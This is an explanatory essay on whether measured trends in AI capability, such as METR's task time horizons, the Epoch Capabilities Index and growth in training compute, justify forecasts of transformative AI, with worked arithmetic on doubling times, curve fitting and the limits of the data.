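# Do trends in AI and robotics research justify forecasts of revolutionary change?

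## What is being claimed when AI research is said to follow a trend?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research produces separate results, such as a program beating the world champion at a game or a language model passing an exam. Forecasters arrange these results by date, look for a regular pattern and extend it into the future. Some conclude that AI will bring revolutionary change, meaning change in the economy and daily life on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Writers on AI policy call a system that would cause such a change "transformative AI". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND drafted by language models and checked by researchers, traces the definition to a 2016 post by the forecaster Holden Karnofsky. Some later forecasters made it measurable as a tenfold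 acceleration of economic growth.

### An inference with four parts

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, contains an example of the reasoning. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could finish software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could finish tasks that take an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could finish tasks that take 12 hours. Anthropic estimates that the length of task its models can finish now doubles roughly every four months, down from every seven. If that pace holds, tasks that take a person weeks could come within reach in 2027.

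To get from there to a forecast of revolution, a forecaster needs four things:

1. Results. Somebody tested each model and recorded correctly what it could do.
2. An indicator, which is a quantity that researchers measure repeatedly and take to stand for progress. Here it is the length of the tasks, in the working time of a skilled human (the "time horizon").
3. A curve that fits the past values and continues past the last of them. Continuing it is extrapolation. Projecting the year in which world population reaches 10 billion is an everyday case.
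4. A consequence, meaning a claim that some level of the indicator would change the world in some particular way.

Anthropic's figures support only the curve. The claim that AI that can complete week-long software tasks would transform an economy needs separate evidence.

"Trend" is a stronger word than "curve", since anyone can draw a curve through three points. A trend is a regular change in an indicator that is larger than the noise and doesn't come from how somebody chose the data. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into building a model, is a fair candidate: Sarma and colleagues put its growth at four- to sixfold a year since 2010 for frontier models, the most capable models of their date. (GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020. It isn't one now.)

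Indicators of ability are usually based on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPT-3 got about 44% right in 2020 on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, an exam covering many academic subjects. By 2024 several models had passed 86%, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. A percentage can't keep doubling, which is one reason forecasters turn to the length of tasks that models can complete, or to composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

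### How each part fails while the others hold

When a benchmark's questions leak into the text used to train a model, some of the scores on a trend curve reflect memorization rather than the skill the forecaster thinks they measure, even if the benchmark is good and the curve fits well. Sarma and colleagues report that researchers have documented such contamination across widely used tests.

Even if every result is sound, there may be no agreed way to put them in order. AI has not followed the convenient sequence that Karnofsky imagines in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, in which it passes a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade one, and so on up to PhD and Nobel-level work, at even intervals over the decades. Computers beat the best humans at chess in 1997, long before any program could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. Karnofsky describes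 one AI researcher calling a new result huge while another calls it a minor advance, and he doubts that anyone could define a vertical axis for "AI impressiveness" without a fight among experts.

Internet adoption gives a nearly pure case of a bad curve. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted a logistic curve, the S-shape that starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling, to the share of people online. He expected the share to settle around 72%. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, set that against a US figure of about 92%, still rising. Nobody disputes the user counts, or that the share of people online is the right measure of adoption. The ceiling was wrong, and in this instance the error lay on the cautious side. (Modis had called his own figure notional.)

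Consequences can lag well behind adoption, and the standard example is electric power in American factories. Sarma and colleagues cite research that puts the productivity gains two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Someone extrapolating the spread of motors in 1900 could have predicted it correctly and still been badly wrong about output. The RAND team therefore separates three dates: when a capability first exists, when people deploy it widely, and when it measurably changes society. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The delay may be shorter for software, though, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

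Even the small step from a test suite to ordinary work rests on an assumption. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, forecasts that within five years AI will automate many software jobs that take a person a month, if the paper's results carry over to real-world software tasks. Dropping that condition comes close to what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised as the first-step fallacy, the belief that early success must be progress towards the goal.

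If part of an argument from a trend fails, the argument no longer supports the forecast, but the forecast may still be true. Karnofsky, for example, thought trends in the impressiveness of AI were unreliable, but on other grounds he still gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060.

### Doubling times and the logarithmic scale

A quantity with a doubling time of $d$ months grows by a factor of $2^{t/d}$ in $t$ months. If the doubling time is seven months, the quantity grows by a factor of $2^{12/7}$, or about 3.3, in one year and about 35 in three years. If the doubling time is four months, the factors are $2^{12/4} = 8$ and 512.

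On an ordinary vertical axis, such a series is almost unreadable because the latest values are so large that all the earlier ones appear close to zero. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying by a given factor always covers the same distance, so the step from one minute to ten takes as much room as the step from ten hours to a hundred. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which bends if the growth rate changes.

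In Anthropic's three examples, the first increase, from four minutes to an hour and a half, is a factor of about 22, or four and a half doublings in a year. The second, from an hour and a half to 12 hours, is a factor of eight, or three doublings in a year. The doubling time therefore lengthens from about 2.7 months to four. Three hand-picked models aren't evidence of a slowdown, but they do show how much the apparent trend depends on which models are plotted.

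If a forecaster has the present level of the indicator wrong by a factor of two, the forecast date moves by one doubling time, which is a matter of months. An error in the doubling time can matter more, because its effect on the date grows with the number of doublings being forecast. For example, going from 12 hours to a working month of about 170 hours takes a little under four doublings, which is about 15 months at the fast rate and about 27 at the slow one.

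### Breakthrough lists and measured series

Popular accounts of AI progress often list achievements, such as systems winning at chess and Go or passing the bar exam. People compile these lists afterwards from whatever impressed them, without counting the attempts that failed or the equally good results from earlier years. Such a list can show that something is possible, but it can't be used to calculate a rate.

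A series of measurements can show how far an advance departs from the earlier trend, and it sometimes makes a list of advances look less impressive. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for discontinuities, meaning jumps in an indicator worth many years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example in which an indicator stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new machine takes it to 800. The increase of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

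AI Impacts found that AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, did not improve the error rate by more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace, although histories of modern AI tend to feature it prominently. The comparison rests on a thin baseline of two earlier years of contest data. The rating of the best chess program also made no jump of more than ten years from 1984 to 2018. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* points out several steps in machine chess, the largest of which came in 2007 and was worth a bit over five years. Even penicillin, widely seen as a medical breakthrough, brought no ten-year jump in the series of US deaths from syphilis when it arrived.

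Data series are not always smooth. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about seven thousand years ahead of its earlier trend. Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 20 contained at least one jump of ten years or more. But this collection also began as a list. The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions from Facebook, Quora, acquaintances and a public bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. They say this skews the sample towards jumps, so 20 in 38 is roughly an upper bound for technology in general.

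A forecaster can also choose among series. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, AI Impacts names several possible measures, including cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injuries. Whitney's machine represents 10 to 25 years of progress in pounds ginned per person per day, but AI Impacts doubts that there was a large jump in cost. A measured series is therefore better evidence than a list only if someone had a reason to choose the indicator before seeing what it would show.

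### Small numbers that grow fast

Karnofsky argues that trends are worth studying, even though extrapolating them can go wrong in many ways, because the world can be about to change without feeling that way. In January 2020 there were few COVID-19 cases and even fewer deaths, and nothing in daily life suggested that schools would close and hospitals would overflow. But the growth rate was alarming, and some people saw the emergency coming by extrapolating it.

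Karnofsky makes the same point with climate. Someone who projected only the recent rise in temperature would expect less warming by 2100 than climatologists do, because climatologists calculate warming from greenhouse gas emissions. His simplest example is water on a stove that has warmed from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit without bubbling, but will bubble at 212°. He therefore wants an underlying quantity that changes regularly, such as the size and cost of AI models, and an argument that transformative AI becomes likely once that quantity reaches some level.

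These analogies work well for the trend itself but much less well for its consequences. Everyone knows the boiling point of water. In early 2020 doctors knew roughly what share of infected people would need a hospital bed, or could soon find out, and physics explains how emissions cause warming. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. This is not much of an objection to Karnofsky, who asks for the argument that would supply one, but it shows how much the analogies leave unproven.

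The COVID-19 case does answer the common complaint that exponential growth never lasts. Epidemics always level off, but in 2020 it mattered whether hospitals would fill up first, and in many places they did. Similarly, a forecaster who expects AI progress to follow an S-curve still has to say at what level it will flatten.

### Who picked the curve?

The opposing worry is that the person who draws the chart creates the pattern. The historian Henry Adams started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and extended his law of acceleration to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted major events in the history of life and technology on two logarithmic axes, as part of his case for a "Singularity", a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

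The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped some decades short of the present. When he extended it in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the Singularity seemed already due. Kevin Kelly's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, in The Technium, adds that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. This happens because the horizontal axis counts years before the present in powers of ten, so a straight line on the chart approaches whatever date the chart-maker calls "now".

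Kelly argues that ordinary exponential charts have a similar defect, and the algebra supports this. If a quantity doubles every $d$ months, shifting its curve in time by $s$ months only multiplies it by a constant, $2^{(t+s)/d} = 2^{s/d} \cdot 2^{t/d}$, so the curve looks identical once the vertical axis is rescaled. The curve therefore appears to be about to rise steeply, whatever the date of the observer.

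Kurzweil conceded to Drum that nobody can validly extend a line on two logarithmic axes, but maintained that a chart with a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis can be valid. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), he replied to Kelly that "singularity" refers to an event horizon, beyond which it is hard to see, and never meant a point of infinity. He seems right about the axes. Kelly's argument refutes the idea that the steep part of an exponential marks a special moment, but it doesn't undermine the kind of forecast Karnofsky has in mind, because a doubling quantity does cross any fixed level on a particular date, whoever draws the chart.

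The choice of curve still matters there, though less dramatically. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports that fitting only data from 2024 and 2025, instead of the whole series since 2019, moves the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier. Both fits are defensible, and sceptics have the same freedom to choose a curve. Modis, a sceptic, believed that he had probably fitted more S-curves than anyone in history, and Kurzweil said the two of them disagreed about how long the curves would take to level off.

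### The camps

Sarma and colleagues group forecasters by their expectations for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Scaling maximalists expect more computing power and AI-assisted research to produce AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Paradigm shift advocates think that deep learning, the method behind current systems, needs substantial new ideas first, and their forecasts range from the 2030s to beyond the 2050s. Economic sceptics may accept an early date for AGI but expect regulation, manufacturing and slow-moving organisations to delay economic transformation until the 2040s or later.

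Fisher and Severini divide the field by confidence instead. Strong transformationalists think technology will inevitably change society radically, and weak ones think it probably will. Weak sceptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the rate of growth or the choice of curve. Strong sceptics deny that anyone can usefully forecast technology that far ahead. If they are right, confident forecasts of stagnation are ruled out too.

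## How do forecasters turn separate results into a trend line?

Optimists and sceptics about AI often argue over the same few charts. To make one, a forecaster has to choose an indicator, collect dated results, keep the best result at each date, put results from different tests on one scale, transform the numbers so that steady growth appears as a straight line, fit a line to them, and estimate how far off that line could be. Most of these steps can be done in more than one reasonable way.

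### Choosing an indicator

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text it hasn't seen before. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The two models differ far more in METR's estimates of the length of task they can finish. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives about four minutes of human work for GPT-4, and his figures imply about six hours for GPT-5.2.

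So a forecaster with the first chart would conclude that OpenAI had nearly stood still, and a forecaster with the second would see a ninetyfold gain. The likely reason is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. (The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the perplexity graph is partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it.)

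Exam-style benchmarks have a different drawback, which is that they stop measuring progress once models approach the maximum score. GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% on Massive Multitask Language Understanding in 2025, and Lee notes that no model can get much above 93% without cheating, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Researchers then write a harder exam. When Humanity's Last Exam was released in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%, and by April 2026 the top score was 44.7%. These percentages can't be used to work out how much harder the second exam is, so forecasters need another way to connect results over more than a few years. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon are two such methods.

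### Which results go into the series

The method behind the index comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four in five are missing. The research organisation Epoch AI produced some of the scores itself with a consistent set-up and gathered the rest from outside sources. The outside testers often used different scaffolds (the software that prompts a model, gives it tools and runs it through the test), and a better scaffold can raise a score without any change in the model.

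To follow the frontier, Ho and colleagues then keep only the models that set a new record when they came out. If successive releases score 40, 38, 45, 44 and 52, the frontier series is 40, 45, 52. This makes sense for measuring what AI can do at all, because a weak new model doesn't change what an older one can do. But the method tends to keep scores that are too high by luck and drop those that are too low, so a noisy frontier line sits somewhat above the true one. If the noise has stayed about the same over the years, this raises the whole line without changing its slope much.

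METR also selects which models to measure, partly because it has limited staff time. On the page where it posts new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says that it may measure a model late or skip it. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, in a release called Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the scaffold, so a trend line that goes back to 2019 has to use their values from the older task set.

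### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues assume that each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, both on the same scale. The model's score on the benchmark should then be

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ is large when the questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to answering most of them. The slope is small when the questions range from easy to very hard.

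With a slope of 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, 88% at two units, and 95% at three. The third unit of capability therefore adds only seven percentage points, while the first adds 23. The method corrects for saturation by counting a small gain in score near the ceiling as a large gain in capability.

To see how the method links models that never took the same test, suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, each with a slope of 1.

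- Ada takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50%. Her capability equals its difficulty, which can serve as the zero of the scale.
- Ben scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts him at 2. He also takes the hard one and scores 27%, so the hard benchmark must lie one unit above him, at 3.
- Cleo takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, which puts her at 3.

Cleo is three units ahead of Ada although they have no test in common, and the equation implies that Ada would have scored about 5% on the hard one. (Ada, Ben and Cleo are language models.)

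In practice nobody knows the slopes in advance, and a comparison that relied on Ben alone would reflect all of his quirks. Ho and colleagues therefore drop any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks and estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. They choose the values that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The data can't determine the scale's zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if you stretch the scale and shrink the slopes to match. So they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

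GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The frontier has risen by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. The method is more credible because its equation doesn't include release dates, so the fitting procedure didn't guarantee the roughly straight line over time.

The weakest assumption is that one number can describe a model. Claude models do better than their estimated capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and several of them do worse on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Gemini models tend to show the opposite pattern. The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would count it twice without adding any data. The fit also probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which hardly any model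 does well yet. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has equal-sized units the way the Celsius scale does.

Epoch AI continually updates the index and publishes it in different units, which it calls points. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using an internal version of the index, estimates 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Both rates describe the period after the slope steepened in 2024, a change that Epoch AI found mainly in measures of programming and mathematics. OpenAI's higher figure comes from the company's own data over little more than a year, so the 2.4-point difference doesn't support strong conclusions.

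### METR's time horizon

METR uses the time a task takes a person as its common scale. It timed people with the relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. The easiest tasks, such as answering a factual question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder tasks in Lee's account is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips, which takes a programmer about eight hours.

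For each model METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. With $t$ for the time a person needs, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta_m\,(\log_2 h_m - \log_2 t)\big).$$

This equation has the same form as the one for the index, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty and the logarithm of $h_m$ in place of capability. METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, whereas Ho and colleagues infer it from the models' scores. Each model has its own slope $\beta_m$, which shows how fast its success rate falls each time the task length doubles.

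When $t = h_m$ the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time, so $h_m$ is the 50% time horizon. To find the 80% horizon one looks for the point where the curve stands at 0.8. There the expression inside $\sigma$ must equal $\ln 4$, about 1.39, which gives

$$t_{80} = h_m \cdot 2^{-1.39/\beta_m}.$$

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon on METR's original task set is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These lengths are 3.4 doublings apart, so $\beta$ is about 0.41. The curve then gives the chance of success at any task length, such as about 71% on tasks that take a person one hour and 39% on tasks that take ten.

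The "nearly five hours" refers to how long the task takes a human, and a model may finish far sooner. It also doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 can reliably complete a five-hour task, since the horizon is by definition the task length at which it fails half the time. Forecasters who care about reliable work prefer the 80% horizon. If $\beta$ were the same for every model, the two horizons would always differ by the same factor and would have the same doubling time. Witkin agrees in a critical essay, *Against the METR graph*, that the rates of improvement are similar. Individual models can depart from this pattern. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

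METR found in 2025 that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether an AI agent will succeed at it. Longer tasks have more steps, and METR suggested that agents fail more because they struggle to string many steps together than because they lack the skill or knowledge for any single step. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that the relation is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

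Lee's figures from METR's chart, with the newest reported value added, look like this:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week |

### Running out of long tasks

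To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that are too long for the model to complete. Such tasks were becoming scarce by early 2026. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, and that the hardest in the January set took about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the confidence interval for its estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate, which he remembered as 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

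Longer tasks would solve this in principle, but someone has to be timed doing them. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee estimates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, assuming METR could find an experienced programmer who was free for a month.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the enlarged task suite that METR published on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, says the suite adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Models did worse on work that required judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that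 GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase every year. This figure has passed through two news outlets and deserves less trust than one taken directly from METR's tables, but it is close to earlier estimates of four months.

Estimated human times are less reliable evidence than measured ones. METR had already used estimates for tasks that none of its human testers completed, and the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error common to all tasks multiplies every horizon by the same number, which raises or lowers the line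 on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, and the new suite extends into the range where human times are hardest to measure.

### Fitting a line and stating the error

For the time horizon the usual transformation is a logarithm. If $h$ doubles every $d$ days, then

$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{T}{d},$$

where $T$ is the release date in days and $a$ sets the height of the line. Regression chooses $a$ and $d$ so that the line passes as near as possible to all the points, and the doubling time is one divided by the slope. The index needs no logarithm at this stage, because the logistic function has already stretched the scores onto an open-ended scale.

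This means that one forecaster can say capability grows in a straight line and another that it grows exponentially, and both can be describing the same progress. Ho and colleagues make the translation explicit. Among models with values on both scales, they find that the time horizon in minutes is about

$$e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58},$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.85, meaning that capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Putting in GPT-4's 1.60 yields 3.8 minutes, and GPT-5's 2.65 yields about three hours, both close to METR's own values. A rise of 0.55 units a year then multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 a year, which is a doubling time of about four months.

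Ramez Naam gives a similar rule of thumb for Epoch AI's points in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, though he thinks both series overstate what AI can do in practice. He equates about five points with one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that conversion, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling time of 4.3 months, and OpenAI's 16.4 points a year to 3.7 months. These results are close to the 3.6 months reported for METR's new suite, which is mildly reassuring because the index draws on many tests besides METR's. But the two series aren't independent evidence, because the conversion itself comes from METR's earlier measurements.

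The stated uncertainty usually covers less than readers assume. Ho and colleagues extend their line three years, to October 2028, and forecast that AI will handle tasks that would take a person 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Almost all of that width comes from uncertainty about the slope. Slopes of 0.45 and 0.67 units a year end up 0.66 units apart after three years, which becomes a factor of 11 when units are converted exponentially to task length. The interval leaves out the chance that the slope will change. Ho and colleagues say this themselves, and note that slower growth in computing power or a speed-up from AI-assisted research could change it.

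### Why the start date matters so much

In METR's table from January 2026, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) one of 320 minutes. (The Decoder's lower figure for Opus 4.5 came from the older task set.) The ratio is about 91, so the number of doublings is

$$\log_2 \frac{320}{3.5} \approx 6.5.$$

The two releases lie 986 days apart, which makes 151 days per doubling.

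METR's own regressions give a doubling time of 196 days for the series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. None of these is a mistake. Starting from Opus 4.5, AI would need almost exactly five more doublings to reach a working month of about 170 hours, so the date it gets there depends on which doubling time is used.

| Line | Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% |
|---|---|---|
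| Regression since 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 only | 151 days | December 2027 |
| Regression since 2023 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Regression since 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 |

(A fitted line needn't pass exactly through Opus 4.5, so METR's own projections would differ a little from these dates.)

Most of the spread comes from one year with little progress. METR's estimate for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, is about four minutes, hardly more than its estimate for GPT-4, released twelve months earlier. Starting the calculation with Claude 3 Opus instead of GPT-4 removes a third of the time but almost none of the progress. Reaching 320 minutes still takes 6.3 doublings, but over about 630 days, or 100 days per doubling.

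Growth was slower before 2023. The rise from GPT-2's two seconds to GPT-4's 3.5 minutes took 6.7 doublings over about four years, or roughly 220 days per doubling. A line fitted to the whole series averages this slower period with the faster one and describes neither well.

A regression reduces the problem because it uses every model in between, but it doesn't remove it. The points at the two ends of the period can shift the slope most, so choosing a later start drops some of the most influential points. It also leaves fewer models and gives more weight to the newest ones, whose horizons METR can measure least well.

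The choice of tasks affects the estimated doubling time almost as much as the choice of start date. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the older task set and 131 days on the January set. That 34-day difference is close to the 42-day difference between the doubling times from the regressions since 2023 and since 2024.

If AI development really changed in 2024, the recent line is the better guide. The obvious candidate for that change is the arrival of reasoning models that autumn, but Ho and colleagues estimated the break from the data and got April, a few months too early to fit that explanation neatly. The newest result somewhat favours the faster lines. Within a year of Opus 4.5's release, METR reported a horizon of a 40-hour work week. That is 7.5 times Opus 4.5's horizon, or 2.9 doublings, so each doubling took at most about 125 days on average. The comparison uses two different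 task sets and relies on press accounts, but it is hard to reconcile with a doubling time of 196 days.

### Compute, spending and algorithms

Some forecasters prefer to extrapolate the inputs to AI models, such as training compute, spending and the efficiency of algorithms. These input indicators are the kind of underlying quantity that Karnofsky asks for. Sarma and colleagues think they have real predictive value, because compute follows from the economics of hardware and investors risk their own money on their expectations.

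Researchers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single additions or multiplications. When a developer doesn't publish the number, outsiders can estimate it. A standard approximation is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of pieces of text it trained on. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion pieces of text, this comes to about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

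Sarma and colleagues give a growth rate of four- to sixfold a year for frontier models, which corresponds to a doubling time between 4.6 and 6 months. The range widens as growth compounds, so after five years the total increase could be anywhere from about 1,000-fold to nearly 8,000-fold.

Growth in compute also depends on spending, which a company can refuse to increase. Compute equals money multiplied by the calculation that a dollar buys. If, for illustration, a dollar buys 40% more calculation every year, fourfold annual growth in compute requires 2.9 times as much money each year, and sixfold growth requires 4.3 times as much. At the lower rate, a training run that cost $100 million would have a successor costing about $19 billion five years later. An extrapolation of compute is therefore also a forecast that somebody will keep paying these rising costs, which a chart of FLOP alone doesn't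 show.

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest of the three to measure, since nobody can count ideas. Ho and colleagues define it by the compute that a developer would need to reach a fixed capability. Their model is

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b,$$

where $F_m$ is training compute, $k$ says how much capability extra compute buys, and $b$ stands for the quality of the algorithms.

They begin with $k$. Compute and algorithms tend to improve together, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart, so Ho and colleagues compare models of different sizes that share one training recipe. They found enough data in three families from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average $k$ is 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. With $k$ fixed, they calculate $b$ for each frontier model and find that it rises by 0.297 a year. The compute needed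 for a given capability then falls each year by a factor of

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

That estimate of six varies widely with $k$. The factor is 4 with the $k$ from LLaMA 2 and 20 with the $k$ from LLaMA 3.1. A low $k$ means that compute contributes little, so better algorithms must account for more of the observed progress, and the formula then divides that larger share by the smaller $k$ inside an exponential. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 value but keep it because they have no strong reason to drop it. Their full range is 1 to 50, and a factor of 1 would mean that algorithms hadn't improved at all. That is hard to believe, but six is still a rough central guess.

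Compute growth of four- to sixfold contributes between 0.23 and 0.30 units of capability a year, and algorithms contribute about 0.30, so the sum is close to the observed 0.55. This match is to be expected, because $b$, the algorithms' contribution, is whatever compute leaves unexplained.

The split is more useful for asking what would happen if one input stalled. If developers stopped increasing training compute, capability would still rise by 0.3 units a year on the central estimate, a little over half the present rate. The range runs from 0.1, which is a near standstill, to 0.5, which is hardly any slowdown. Even these estimates assume that researchers could keep finding better algorithms at the same pace without ever larger training runs to test them on.

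## Is the trend in AI progress real, and is it exponential?

A straight line on a logarithmic chart of AI progress could mislead in two ways. The line could be an artefact of how people measured the models, when nothing actually grew at that rate. Or the growth could be real but about to level off. Better measurement can settle whether the growth happened, but not when it will stop.

### How many independent measurements are there?

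Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but audited the data instead. He recorded 62 models and 144 dated events up to 12 August 2026, including model releases, benchmark results and corrections to benchmarks. Three problems kept him from fitting the trend he wanted.

To relate capability to training compute, Costa needed models with public figures for both, and he found seven. All 35 open-weight models in his sample (models that anyone can download) had a compute estimate, but none had a METR time horizon. Of the 27 closed models, 26 had a horizon and only eight had a compute estimate. The gap in available data is probably narrower than his sample suggests. METR's log includes 2025 measurements of several open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but Costa took his horizons from the newer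 task set.

Costa also had trouble linking one version of a benchmark to the next. METR has measured horizons for seven models on both of its task sets, and a doubling on the old set corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. The same models therefore seem to improve faster when METR measures them with the newer tasks. Dividing the older doubling time of 165 days by 1.2 gives 137 days, which accounts for most of the drop to the 131 days that METR found after the switch. Seven models are too few to estimate this ratio precisely. Costa estimates that he could reliably detect only a discrepancy of about 25%, and that detecting one of 10% would take about 31 models.

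Finally, 52 of the 71 quantitative results in his record came from METR. If METR's tasks or scoring rules are biased, all 52 share the bias, so they can't count as separate confirmations.

Costa says that these percentages describe his selection of models and can't represent the whole field. His audit does more damage to forecasts that predict time horizons from compute, which rely on a handful of models, than to forecasts based on release dates, which need no compute figures. The heavy reliance on METR is a fair worry, but the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on dozens of benchmarks from many testers, has also risen steadily. A quirk of METR's tasks is therefore unlikely to have produced the growth.

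### How far off can a single horizon be?

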